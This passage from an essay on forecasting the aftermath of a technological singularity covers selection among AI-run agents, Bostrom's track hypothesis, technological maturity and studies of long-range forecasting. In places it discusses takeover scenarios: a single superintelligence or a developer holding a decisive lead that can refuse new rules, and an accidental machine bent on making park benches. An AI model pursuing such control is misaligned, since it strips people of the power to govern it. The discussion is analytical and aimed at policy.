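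Selection can support forecasts about agents whose thinking nobody understands. Suppose two AI-run companies start at the same size, and one grows by 10% a year and the other by 9%. After 500 years, the faster-growing company makes up about 99% of their combined size. Forecasters could predict this without knowing what either company makes, but only if both remain free to compete and keep their growth rates. They could not rely on the forecast if a ruler could stop the faster company from expanding.

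In his comment, Bostrom also expected economic reasoning to predict some of competing agents' behaviour, but he suspected that there might be only one agent. In that case, he thought, forecasters should consider its values. People will create the first superintelligence, so they may be able to choose its values, and its technology would let it reshape the world to fit them. Forecasters could therefore list the values that influential people are likely to hold at the time and work out which state of the world would best fulfil each. Bostrom called this the track hypothesis, because once events had started along a track towards one of these states, they would continue until they reached it.

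The track hypothesis assumes that the builders make no serious mistake. Bostrom thought a superintelligence could have the sole purpose of turning the universe into park benches, but he found it hard to imagine why anyone would build one. Someone could build one by accident, and a forecaster who considered only what people wanted would miss that outcome. The hypothesis also requires the winner to keep control. A 1% chance of losing control each year compounds to a 63% chance over a century, so the winner's position would have to be far more secure than any government's has ever been.

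Selection and the track hypothesis can give opposite forecasts. If many agents compete, the fastest-growing ones prevail, whatever their creators wanted, but if one agent is in control, its values prevail even if they slow growth. Which forecast applies depends on who holds power, and neither method can predict that. Bostrom's prediction that a superintelligence would spread into space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light could hold in either case. A single expanding group would be enough to start this, so the prediction fails only if everyone able to expand declines to or is stopped.

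Vinge partly conceded, admitting that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson, though his intuition still favoured the strong claim that superhumans would be unknowable. He defended a milder claim, that progress in a superhuman world would be qualitatively less understandable than progress in the past. He also now found it more plausible that the self-aware part of a superhuman mind would be little greater than a human intellect, but with extraordinarily good intuition. Hanson mostly accepted that Vinge didn't literally mean "unknowable", and turned to timing. By the end, their disagreement about predictability was one of degree.

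Hanson had made a related point on the same mailing list two months earlier. Someone thought that forecasts for 2098 made in 1998 would be essentially no better than forecasts made in 1898. Hanson replied that a forecaster can do better without safely ruling anything out, by assigning a higher probability to what actually happens.

### Technological maturity

Bostrom later proposed a forecast that doesn't depend on who is in control. He defines technological maturity as a state in which a civilisation has come close to the maximum feasible productivity and control over nature. He argues that if research never effectively stops, it will eventually provide every important capability that is technologically possible. The forecast covers the end state but not the path to it, much as we can expect people who keep working on a jigsaw puzzle to finish it without knowing the order in which they will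 place the pieces.

The answers to some questions about a mature civilisation depend on physics rather than on its history. For example, whether it will have superconductors that work at room temperature and normal pressure depends on whether such materials can exist. This holds whether the research takes ten years or ten thousand, and whether people or machines do it. Such forecasts give no dates, however, and in many cases we don't yet know what is physically possible.

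The forecast also depends on research continuing. Most of the nearer ceilings on Ord's list would only delay maturity, since someone could eventually replace silicon chips or neural networks with something better. Extinction or a permanent ban on research would prevent it. Maturity is therefore a weaker forecast of where progress will level off than it first appears, because the argument doesn't show how likely research is to continue until it reaches the limit.

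We can't infer a civilisation's values from its technology. A civilisation that filled its galaxy with park benches could have exactly the same technology as one that filled it with happy people. Vinge suggested that after the singularity, any goal that people could state and objectively check might be attainable. The physicist Michael Nielsen gave counterexamples, which Vinge accepted. But even if every such goal were attainable, that wouldn't help us predict which ones anyone would pursue.

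### The record of long-range forecasts

Even if these methods can work in principle, people may not be good at using them. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for evidence on forecasts made at least ten years ahead and concluded that we can learn little from past exercises. Many of the forecasts were too vague to check. For example, forecasters in 1964 predicted "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988 without saying how accurate a reliable forecast would be. Forecasters also seldom stated how confident they were, and reviewers usually had no simple method, such as extending the existing trend, to compare the forecasts with.

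Precise forecasts are easier to judge. In 1980, forecasters predicted a world population of 6.35 billion for 2000, only a few per cent too high, whereas the doomsday formula had given 6.9 billion. But one success shows little, because anyone can find a good or bad forecast with hindsight. *Dan Luu futurist prediction methods and accuracy*, a forum post, summarises a detailed review in which Luu finds the record of futurists quite bad, contradicting the writer Holden Karnofsky's more favourable verdict. Such disagreement is unsurprising when so many of the predictions are vague and need interpretation.

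The best evidence since then comes from a small study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and three co-authors. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 people made in 1997, looking 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. In both years, participants estimated the chance that particular countries would become declared nuclear powers, and in 1997 they also estimated the chance that borders would change. The error is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who always answered 50% would score 0.25.

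| | Nuclear weapons | Borders |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on which a change occurred within 25 years | 5 of 42 | 9 of 40 |
| Average error of specialists | 0.034 | 0.097 |
| Average error of non-specialists | 0.057 | 0.092 |

On nuclear weapons, specialists did better than both non-specialists and a method that was given in advance how often changes would occur but not where. On borders, both groups beat that method, but specialists had no advantage, and errors grew with the length of the forecast 2.5 times as fast as they did for nuclear weapons. Knowledge can therefore improve a forecast made 25 years ahead, but how much it helps depends on the subject.

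This evidence gives limited support for forecasting beyond an asymptote. Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose things that change slowly, and few of the forecasters were specialists. They also rescored the forecasts under alternative histories. The specialists' advantage would have been larger if Iran had acquired nuclear weapons before 2022, but would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war. A technological singularity would be at least as great a break with the past as a nuclear war. It could also make slow variables change quickly, so that forecasts of them would reach fewer years ahead.

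### Deciding before the transition

Bostrom pointed out in 1998 that if the aftermath of the transition were completely unpredictable, there would be no reason to steer the transition, because nobody could say whether a given action would make the aftermath better or worse. Decision-makers who reject that extreme view still have limited knowledge, and conditional forecasts are one way to work with it.

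An ordinary long-range forecast multiplies the probabilities of many steps. *The promises and pitfalls of long term forecasting*, another forum post, objects that such forecasts read more like opinion polls than predictions. If an outcome requires ten steps and each has an 80% chance, the outcome has an 11% chance. At 90% per step, it has a 35% chance, so a modest disagreement about each step triples the answer. A conditional forecast avoids much of this sensitivity by taking some of the steps as given. For example, "If one company controls all advanced AI and nobody can remove its directors, the directors' values will matter more than the voters'" gives a government a reason to prevent such a monopoly without an estimate of how likely it is. But conditional forecasts can cover only conditions that someone has thought of.

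Forecasters can use scenarios to describe several possible futures without choosing between them. Vinge used them to find symptoms to watch for and the safest strategies. In one of his scenarios, the singularity never happens because software improves only with the logarithm of hardware power, so each thousandfold increase in computing power improves software no more than the one before. He also proposed an early test of which scenario was coming true. He would bet on stagnation if programmers went on designing systems step by step, and would expect a singularity if the most powerful systems came to look more like living things, whose behaviour nobody fully specifies.

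The symptom Vinge described has appeared, since developers now train neural networks instead of writing out their behaviour line by line. This counts in favour of using scenarios, though his description was loose enough to fit several kinds of software. Scenarios are less useful for deciding how much to spend on each possibility, because a vivid story can seem likelier than it is. Vinge acknowledged that his scenarios were not consistent with one another.

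A decision often requires only a rough probability. Suppose a safeguard costs 1 unit and would prevent a loss of 20 units if one developer gained a decisive lead. It is worth buying if the chance of such a lead is above 5%, so someone who puts the chance at 10% and someone who puts it at 60% can agree to pay for it. They don't need to know which developer would win, what it would do, or where progress would level off. But they must be confident that the safeguard would work, and that confidence is hard to justify if the world may change beyond recognition.

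This favours measures that take effect before or during the transition, when existing laws and institutions still work. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse argue that people can't leave every problem to later, more capable AI systems, because some decisions will come early and be hard to reverse. A cure for a disease can usually wait for those systems, but rules about who may control them can't, because a person or company with a decisive lead may be able to refuse any new rules.

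The same reasoning supports keeping options open when nobody knows which values should prevail. A constitution that limits every ruler's power is useful under many different values, and later generations, who will know more, can amend it. But if developers are racing, those who hold back to keep options open may lose to someone who doesn't.
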